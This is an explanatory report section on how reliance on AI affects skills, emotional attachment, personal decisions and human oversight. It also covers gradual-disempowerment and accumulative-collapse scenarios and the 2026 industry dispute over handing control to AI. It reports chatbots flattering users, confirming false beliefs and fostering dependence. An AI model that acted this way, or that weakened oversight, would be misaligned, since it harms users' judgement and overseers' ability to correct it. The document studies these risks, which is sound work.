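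Other trials have found that AI can improve learning. Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested a purpose-built AI tutor with 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor as in a well-taught class, and in less time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI coach assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of about five-sixths of the group.

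The difference seems to depend on whether learners do the exercises themselves, as with the empathy coach, or can have the AI do them, as with the basic maths tutor. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records on an open website with entry to contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results fit the idea that these contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it to avoid practising. If so, tests without AI can reveal a loss of skill that doesn't show in assisted work.

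### Losing skills that experts already have

The most direct evidence on experts comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Many now use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that randomised trials consistently show doctors find more adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they use this AI.

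Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres worked without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. The share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused the whole fall, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one in 17 of the later examinations. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the study wasn't randomised, and that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the result.

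*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer Norwegian trial that found no such fall. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one growth. The Polish study counted adenomas, while the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

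| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared here | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that none of the gain lasted once the doctors stopped using it. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved between the first and last stages and three got worse.

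Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of skill might appear during use and then fade. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never came to rely on the system. It didn't help them find more polyps, so they may have paid it little attention. Removing it would then have made little difference.

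It is also unclear whether learning with AI from the start does harm. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

### Emotional dependence

Researchers can count how often radiologists accept wrong suggestions from AI. Nguyen and colleagues point out that emotional reliance has no equivalent measure of error, because nobody can say how much comfort from a chatbot is too much. Studies therefore measure attachment, loneliness and wellbeing separately, and the results aren't always consistent.

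Social use of AI is common. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who had were lonelier, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can have been relying on AI alone. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant social or emotional interactions with chatbots (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

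Randomised trials can separate cause from effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Those with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and wanted future AI companionship more, each by 6 points on a 100-point scale.

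At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. Attachment grew as enjoyment faded, a combination psychologists associate with dependence. 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will follow this pattern. The effects were strongest for moderately warm versions, and typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to that level.

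The warm versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Four weeks may be too short for harm to appear, and people who struggle most with attachment would be a small part of a sample that represents the general population.

Other trials also give little sign of harm to the average user. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion made no overall difference to their loneliness or relationships. In the four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to the chatbot for longer were slightly lonelier and more dependent on it. But the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, as *A Longitudinal Randomized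 Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out.

Talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that it did so about as well as talking to another person. This is compatible with the month-long trials, since the relief from a conversation may not last a month.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), one of two studies that followed users for a year, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling more isolated, but this result came from a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, while chatbot use didn't predict a significant loss of connection. The broader measure therefore supports the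 view that lonely people seek out AI companions more than the view that AI companions make people lonely.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using it heavily spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing, but the link was very weak. Initial use one standard deviation above average was associated, through continued use, with wellbeing only about 0.03 standard deviations lower. The order of events is also unclear, because continued use, time with other people and wellbeing were all measured in the same follow-up survey. Although the analysis adjusted for earlier wellbeing, some people may have become unhappy during the year, withdrawn from their friends, and only then turned to the chatbot.

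Averages like these can hide serious harm to a few people. They also don't measure the control that users can lose, whether or not they are lonely, when a company changes or closes a service they depend on. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

### Handing over decisions

People act on chatbots' advice about their own lives. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, more than 2,000 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, some of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. About three-quarters of those who asked for advice later said they had followed it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the people who had asked for advice felt no better than those who had talked about their hobbies. Following a chatbot's advice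 does not necessarily mean losing control of one's life, since people also follow advice from friends and doctors without doing so.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to identify when advice goes too far. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They used other Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Because transcripts rarely show people's true values, they mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. They looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

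| Type of disempowerment | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only the chatbot to decide what is right | 0.01% to 0.08% | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user leaves decisions in many areas of life to the chatbot | 0.01% to 0.08% | 0.018% |

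Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few later expressed regret, writing that the messages weren't really them or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

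Signs of distorted actions appeared in about one conversation in 5,500, which would be about 18,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. The true rate could be higher, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to the same conversation to complain. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user who handed over one small decision every day for a year.

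The ratings of potential could also exaggerate the problem. As the paper acknowledges, a patient who defers to a doctor is in a similar position, and whether this is harmful depends on what the doctor does. The study did not compare Claude users with people who take such questions to a friend, a priest or an astrologer. Some users who asked Claude what to text a partner would otherwise have got worse advice from someone else.

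Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values. Developers who train models on users' immediate reactions may therefore encourage some of the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbots had changed or the people rating them had.

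The hardest question is when delegation counts as a loss. People have always handed tasks to tools and experts, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard a lost skill as disempowering in itself. Someone with satellite navigation loses little by not knowing how to find their way by the stars. On this view, the voter in the first section who lets a chatbot choose his candidate loses nothing if its choice fits his values. But he has to know enough about politics to tell whether it does, and if he stops following politics altogether, he won't notice when the advice gets worse.

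### Why reliance weakens human oversight

Many AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, depend on a person who can notice a system's mistakes and overrule it. That person needs the skill to recognise a mistake and enough attention to look for one, and working with a reliable system can reduce both. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people to handle the unusual cases that the machine can't, while taking away the everyday practice that would give them the skill to do so.

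Attention suffers because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images, like those from a baggage scanner, for a particular type of object. The volunteers missed 16% of the objects when one image in ten contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did. AI may also narrow where people look. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking possible growths.

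If overseers missed AI errors at the same rates, better AI would still be safer overall, even though its overseers would be less alert. In 10,000 decisions, a system that is wrong 10% of the time makes 1,000 errors, and an overseer who misses 16% of them lets 160 through. A system that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 errors, and an overseer who misses 30% of them lets 30 through.

A loss of skill has no such compensation. If the overseer of the better system gradually forgot how to do the job and began to miss 60% of the system's errors, 60 would get through instead of 30, even though the system hadn't changed. People might not notice, because the overseer would still be approving decisions as before.

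Even skilled, attentive overseers don't always improve decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, partly because people can overrule correct answers as well as wrong ones. Requiring human review therefore protects people only if the reviewers can tell good output from bad.

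Regular practice without the system may help people keep their skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because overusing autopilot could leave them less able to recover an aircraft quickly. Hospitals could similarly schedule some examinations without AI and track how many growths each doctor finds, though patients in those examinations might lose the benefit of AI.

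### Which effect has the best evidence

The best-supported finding is that people accept wrong answers from AI. The effect is large and appears within minutes, and researchers have produced it in both experts and the general public by controlling when the AI is wrong. How often this causes harm in daily life is less certain, because errors may be rarer than in an experiment and people may check more carefully when a lot is at stake.

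Randomised trials also show that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, although good AI tutors avoid this. The evidence that AI erodes experts' skills comes mainly from the Polish colonoscopy study, and the Norwegian trial gives reason to doubt it. Trials have established that warm chatbots increase emotional attachment, but not that they make the average user lonelier or less well. The evidence is weakest for the claim that people lose control over their lives by handing decisions to AI. To test it, researchers would have to know what someone values and follow their choices for years, and Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time.

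## Should these harms be given more weight?

The best reason to give these harms more weight is that they may make other dangers worse. People who can't agree on facts, or who no longer check what AI tells them, may respond badly to a pandemic or an AI accident. The direct harm could also be large, because more than a billion people use AI, but nobody has measured it well enough to compare it with a rare catastrophe. The low coverage of these harms in risk frameworks is a much weaker reason to give them more weight.

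Giving these harms more weight could mean anything from adding a line to a taxonomy to setting a threshold that can block a product's release. The threshold needs a stronger argument because it may cost a developer a lot of money, while adding a line takes almost no effort.

### Does low coverage show neglect?

Only 16% of risk taxonomies mention loss of consensus reality, while 63% mention unfair discrimination. If organisations work mainly on the risks they list, they may be doing too little to protect shared facts. But low coverage doesn't show that a risk needs more attention. Even fewer taxonomies mention the welfare of AI systems, so by the same reasoning it would deserve a bigger increase in attention.

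Counts of research papers are better evidence of neglect, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found very few papers on threats to users' thinking. Neglect matters because the tenth researcher to study a problem will probably discover more than the thousandth. But adding researchers helps only if the problem is serious and they can make progress on it. Loss of consensus reality may have attracted little work partly because nobody knows how to measure it.

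Standard advice on risk doesn't mention neglect. Saeri and colleagues note that NIST tells organisations to set priorities because their resources are limited. The international standard ISO 31000 advises them to weight each harm by its likelihood and divide their effort in proportion. That rule is incomplete, because money spent on a harm nobody can reduce is wasted.

### Why discrimination gained coverage sooner

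Discrimination by AI has identifiable victims. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a picture of a shoplifter. He could describe what had happened to him, and he sued the city.

Existing law also applied. The United States banned employment discrimination in 1964, and federal guidelines from 1978 give a rule of thumb for detecting it. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, regulators generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. A hiring program that accepts 50% of men and 35% of women fails this test, because 35 is 70% of 50.

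Researchers could therefore produce striking figures early on. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites both studies as examples of discrimination by AI.

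Overreliance had none of these advantages. People who trust a chatbot too much often believe it has helped them, and courts don't usually treat weaker judgement as an injury. This is starting to change for emotional dependence. California passed its law on companion chatbots after widely reported lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. Lawsuits are less likely to lead to laws on loss of consensus reality, because no individual can easily sue over it.

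The gap in coverage therefore seems to depend at least as much on how easily people can prove a harm as on how serious they think it is. Discrimination may still deserve the attention it gets, since a harm can be both easy to prove and serious.

### Do other risks depend on shared facts?

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes people use to produce, share and judge reliable information. They held workshops on imaginary crises and concluded that democracies need reliable information to act together against a pandemic or climate change. One of the report's co-authors wrote in The Star (2022) that people might know exactly how to save the world and still fail to do it because the information around them was too degraded.

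Measles shows how a false rumour could undermine a solution that works. About 95% of a population needs to be immune to prevent outbreaks, so a rumour that persuades one parent in ten to refuse the vaccine can lead to outbreaks even if the other nine are well informed.

Some dangers can be handled with less agreement. A few specialists can repair a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, even if the public is deeply divided. Shared facts matter most when millions of people have to cooperate, as in a pandemic, or when voters have to support something expensive, such as cutting emissions.

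The COVID-19 pandemic also gives some reason for optimism. Scientists developed vaccines within a year and health services delivered billions of doses, despite widespread false claims. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that good information is easier to obtain than ever, although people must also be willing to take notice of it.

Research on epistemic security relies heavily on invented scenarios. Tech Policy Press describes a later set from workshops by the think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. It presents epistemic security as a main factor in how well a society copes with crises. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses that planners have missed, but they can't show how often poor information turns a manageable crisis into a disaster.

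When people rely too much on AI instead of their own judgement, they oversee it less effectively, which makes safety failures more likely to cause harm. Even an organisation that cares only about safety therefore has a reason to test for overreliance.

### Could people lose control gradually?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but even more because these systems can't run without people. About 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output, so businesses mostly produce things for people who work. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in armies and obey the law voluntarily,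 so even autocrats have some reason to look after them.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, this protection weakens. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can also spend those profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. People might end up unable to afford food and land, or they might live comfortably but no longer direct the economy.

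The argument about culture is the most relevant to shared information. Some ideas spread even though they harm the people who believe them. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers also lost the people who spread it, which limited the harm. If AI systems create and spread most cultural material, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. AI could also produce new versions of it faster than people learn to resist them.

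However, the arguments about the economy and the state would hold even if everyone agreed on the facts, so gradual disempowerment is a better reason to give weight to loss of agency than to loss of consensus reality. It also concerns the power of whole populations, which is different from one user's dependence on a chatbot.

### Could small harms lead to a collapse?

Kasirzadeh gives shared facts a larger role. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a single abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

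Her example is set in 2040. AI has polluted public debate with deepfakes and personalised propaganda, put many people out of work, spread surveillance and made digital devices insecure. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because years of disinformation have divided people and destroyed trust, governments struggle to restore order or cooperate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

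*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a related process, "epistemic erosion", in which no single AI product does serious damage but many together undermine shared knowledge. People may then develop a kind of learned helplessness and stop trying to find out what is true because checking has become too difficult.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a crisis can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But connections also let unaffected regions send help, and COVID-19 did not cause a general collapse. She also considers the objection that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will interact. She answers that the world really is this complicated and that researchers should monitor it for warning signs. That is sensible, but until someone specifies those signs,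 it is hard to say what evidence would count against her theory.

### How likely are these scenarios?

Both scenarios require many things to go wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) represents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to survive. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six main claims. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. At 60% each, it would be under 5%.

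Arguments about sudden catastrophe can be just as long. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on AI systems that seek power also has six premises. Carlsmith multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Length alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss the slow scenarios but not the sudden ones.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes the problem worse, but not feedback that would slow it down. People who dislike what is happening may protest, form movements or demand new laws, and some already do. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

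Kulveit and colleagues expected this objection. They answer that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because economic pressure also affects the governments and public debate they would use to resist. Jedlička still gives a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable and to consider these scenarios less likely. But people can resist effectively only if they understand what is happening and agree on enough facts to act together, so his criticism is also a reason to protect those abilities.

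One clear reason to prioritize sudden catastrophes is that nobody can learn from an extinction. Slow harms may also become irreversible, but they leave more time to notice and correct mistakes. The two may therefore need different kinds of attention. Kasirzadeh recommends strict central control of the most advanced AI to prevent sudden disasters, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors for accumulating harm.

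### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give up control to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Supporters of this view argue, for example, that people should drive much less once evidence shows that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

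Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often called for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

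Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

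On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase.

Part of the disagreement is about why agency matters. If people value control only because it leads to good results, they should give it up wherever AI reliably does better, but if they also value governing themselves, better results alone don't justify giving it up. Amodei took the second position when he drew a comparison with autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it made decisions more efficiently.

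It is also unclear whether people can delegate tasks to AI without also delegating government. Suppose AI systems separately draft a country's laws, assess its welfare claims, plan its budget and summarise the news for its voters. Each system performs a task, and elected politicians formally approve the results, but people may have little real influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push organisations in this direction. Laws could slow this shift by requiring human judgement in courts or ministries, provided the people involved could still do the work.

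Many in the industry seem to expect humans to hand over control to AI, without wanting it to happen. In a lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this expectation a "silent consensus" and said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI developer who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity and preferred this only to everyone dying.

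People could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand the finance, politics and science that affect their lives.

The dispute shows that leading developers consider human agency important, yet none of the five frontier safety frameworks compared earlier has a threshold for its loss. Because the dispute concerns future systems and whole societies, it provides no evidence that chatbots harm their users today.

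### Can small harms outweigh a rare catastrophe?

Even rare effects can occur in many conversations when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs and about 300,000 involving a severely vulnerable user. These figures count potential harm and vulnerability, so they don't directly measure actual damage.

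To compare such harms with a catastrophe, one needs a common unit. The following example uses years of healthy life lost over five years, and all its numbers are assumptions:

- One billion people use AI. Bad information and overreliance cost each of them the equivalent of one day of healthy life a year.
- There is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills one million people, each of whom loses 40 years of life.

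The everyday harm is 1 billion × 5 days, or about 13.7 million years. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 10% × 1 million × 40 years, or 4 million years. On these numbers, the everyday harm is more than three times as large. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Everyday harm, in years of life | Catastrophe, in years of life | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.7 million | 4 million | Everyday harm |
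| Users lose one hour a year instead of one day | 0.6 million | 4 million | Catastrophe |
| The catastrophe has a 2% chance | 13.7 million | 0.8 million | Everyday harm |
| The catastrophe kills 10 million people | 13.7 million | 40 million | Catastrophe |
| The catastrophe is a 1-in-10,000 chance that all 8 billion people die | 13.7 million | 32 million | Catastrophe |

The ranking reverses if the average user loses less than about seven hours a year, and nobody knows the real figure. Most trials of AI companions found no measurable harm to the average user, and chatbots also save people time and give useful advice, so the net effect could be positive. Multiplying a guess about the average user by a billion can therefore be very misleading, although a gain for one user doesn't make up for serious harm to another.

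Extinction matters even more to the result. Under these assumptions, any chance of extinction above about 1 in 23,000 over the five years outweighs the everyday harm, even without counting future generations. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500, every five years.

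But the same calculation can support protecting shared facts. Suppose a divided society responds badly to a dangerous AI system, and this raises the chance of extinction from 1% to 1.01%. That increase adds an expected loss of 32 million years, more than twice the everyday harm in the example. For anyone who takes extinction seriously, this indirect effect could therefore matter more than all the direct harm to users. No one has measured the effect, and it could be close to zero.

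Some philosophers reject this kind of addition. T. M. Scanlon (1998) imagined a technician trapped by equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him only by interrupting a football match that millions were watching. Scanlon argued that they should interrupt it however many viewers there were, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. On this view, a billion lost days might not outweigh one death.

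The comparison also leaves out what people can do about each harm. A smaller harm can be the better one to work on first if reducing it takes few resources. A design change that removed a tenth of the everyday harm would save about 1.4 million years, while reducing the chance of the original catastrophe from 10% to 9% would save 0.4 million.

### How much of the harm comes from AI?

Newspapers, politicians and social media were damaging public knowledge long before ChatGPT was released in 2022. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016.

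The latest technology may not be the main cause of such trends. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that political polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet and social media least. If the internet had been the main cause, polarisation would probably have grown most among the people who used it most.

Priorities should depend on how much AI adds to a problem. Its contribution may be a small share of a very large problem and still be worth preventing. Discrimination by employers and landlords also long predates AI, yet most taxonomies include it. Anyone who leaves out loss of consensus reality because it is an old problem should explain why they wouldn't leave out discrimination for the same reason.

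AI may also change how a society produces knowledge. Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to increasingly conduct research, report news and organise archives, rather than only answer questions. If AI systems also check each other's work, human review could disappear, and people would lose one of the main ways they catch errors. This is a forecast, but newspapers and social media could not have caused such a change alone.

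Developers' responsibility is clearer for emotional dependence than for political division, because a chatbot's warmth, memory and constant availability are features that they choose.

### Who should deal with these harms?

Longer lists can leave too little time for each risk. An auditor with 120 hours could spend 15 hours on each of eight risks, but only five on each of 24. Listing a risk can also give false reassurance if a company only writes a paragraph about it. These are good reasons to rank the risks, but not necessarily to leave any out, since an auditor can decide after a short review that most need no further work.

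Another objection is that other institutions are better suited to addressing these harms. Schools can teach students to check sources, and media regulators can enforce standards for broadcasters. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by asking who can address a risk, who has an obligation to do so, and whose failure to act would allow the harm to happen. By these criteria, schools have some responsibility for students' judgement. But a teacher can't stop a chatbot from flattering its users or make it indicate when an answer is uncertain.

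The maths experiment in Turkey shows how responsibility could be divided between schools and developers. A school could choose the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers only because someone had built it, and its developers needed teachers' help with the hints.

Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but considered users and the public the most vulnerable. When the people who can prevent a harm don't suffer from it, they may have too little reason to act. Competition may not correct this, because users often like the flattering answers that weaken their judgement.

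Developers can already test their products for flattery, overreliance and signs of emotional dependence, and make changes if the results are bad. Public bodies are better placed to fund research on whether a whole country has stopped agreeing on facts, and to compare the effects of different companies' products.

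## Can a framework cover them without policing truth or personal choice?

A framework can cover overreliance without ruling on political questions or telling adults how to live, especially in fields such as medicine, where later tests show whether the AI was right. Loss of consensus reality is much harder to cover this way, because someone has to choose which facts people ought to share. Some measures, such as labels on AI-generated images, avoid most of these judgements, but their benefits in trials have been small or inconsistent.

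### Who decides what counts as misinformation?

People can accept that falsehoods do harm and still oppose rules on misinformation, because such rules give someone the power to decide what is false, and that person may use it wrongly. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be mistaken. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, as American intelligence agencies investigated where the virus came from.

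Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, asks readers to imagine a government run by their political enemies controlling chatbots' answers. It could make chatbots refuse to discuss immigration enforcement or the horrors of slavery. Barthold quotes a 1945 Supreme Court opinion, according to which America's founders "did not trust any government to separate the true from the false".

The White House gave a similar reason for telling NIST to remove misinformation from its framework. But the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also says the federal government should only buy AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas". An official must then judge which answers are true, so the government keeps much of the power the plan objects to.

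Officials have already stretched vague rules. *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2024) describes how Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of the Digital Services Act, wrote to X shortly before Elon Musk interviewed an American presidential candidate there. Breton warned that the Commission was watching for content that might incite violence or hatred. Calvet-Bademunt also argues that companies will remove lawful speech to avoid fines.

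Governments can control AI output without new AI laws. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) reports on a study of 12 countries and regions, which found that governments often do so through older laws, such as those on national security. The effects may cross borders. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that leading American and Chinese models were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression.

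American courts have taken the objection seriously. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false (The Washington Times, 2024). A federal court struck down California's ban on "materially deceptive" AI content about elections after a satirical website and others challenged it (Lyons, 2025, *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*). Even rules about voting procedures can fail. In August 2026 an appeals court put free speech ahead of a Minnesota law against election disinformation, in a case about a group that discourages people with felony convictions from voting (Cox, 2026, *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons*).

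But the First Amendment restricts only governments. Barthold argues that it also protects developers' choices about what their models say, so a developer that makes its chatbot cite sources is using the freedom Barthold defends. The legal objection is much weaker against a company's own framework than against a law. The worry about power still applies, because one company's decisions can affect what hundreds of millions of people read.

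### May adults choose to depend on AI?

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Suppose a widower talks to an AI companion every evening, knows that it is a program, and prefers it to the local social club. A rule that made the companion colder or limited his hours would take a decision away from him to protect his autonomy. Regulators also couldn't be confident that the rule would make him happier, because trials haven't shown that companions harm the average user.

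Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Barthold finds the same principle in American law, including a 1969 ruling that the state can't tell a man what to read or watch at home, and concludes that the state may not treat citizens as too gullible or impressionable to handle disfavoured ideas. RealClearWire's *Senate’s Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) makes a similar case against the GUARD Act, a bill that would limit access to AI companions. Rules meant for children can also affect adults if everyone has to prove their age. Coleman (2026) warned Kentucky's legislature, in testimony for the free-speech group FIRE, that age checks threaten the right to speak anonymously.

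Mill's example of an unsafe bridge suggests a reply. A passer-by may pull a man back from a bridge that is certain to collapse if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. Someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent court cases is like the man who hasn't heard about the bridge, and telling them doesn't take away any choice, but the widower has already been warned.

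The argument is less clear when a product makes it hard to stop. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Limiting the features that cause this could help people do what they themselves want. Developers can also set a protective default that adults may change, an approach Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended in *Nudge* (2008). For example, a companion could suggest a break after an hour and let the widower turn the reminder off.

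### Measures that need less judgement

Several measures avoid ruling on disputed claims or on how people should live, but each still requires somebody to judge something.

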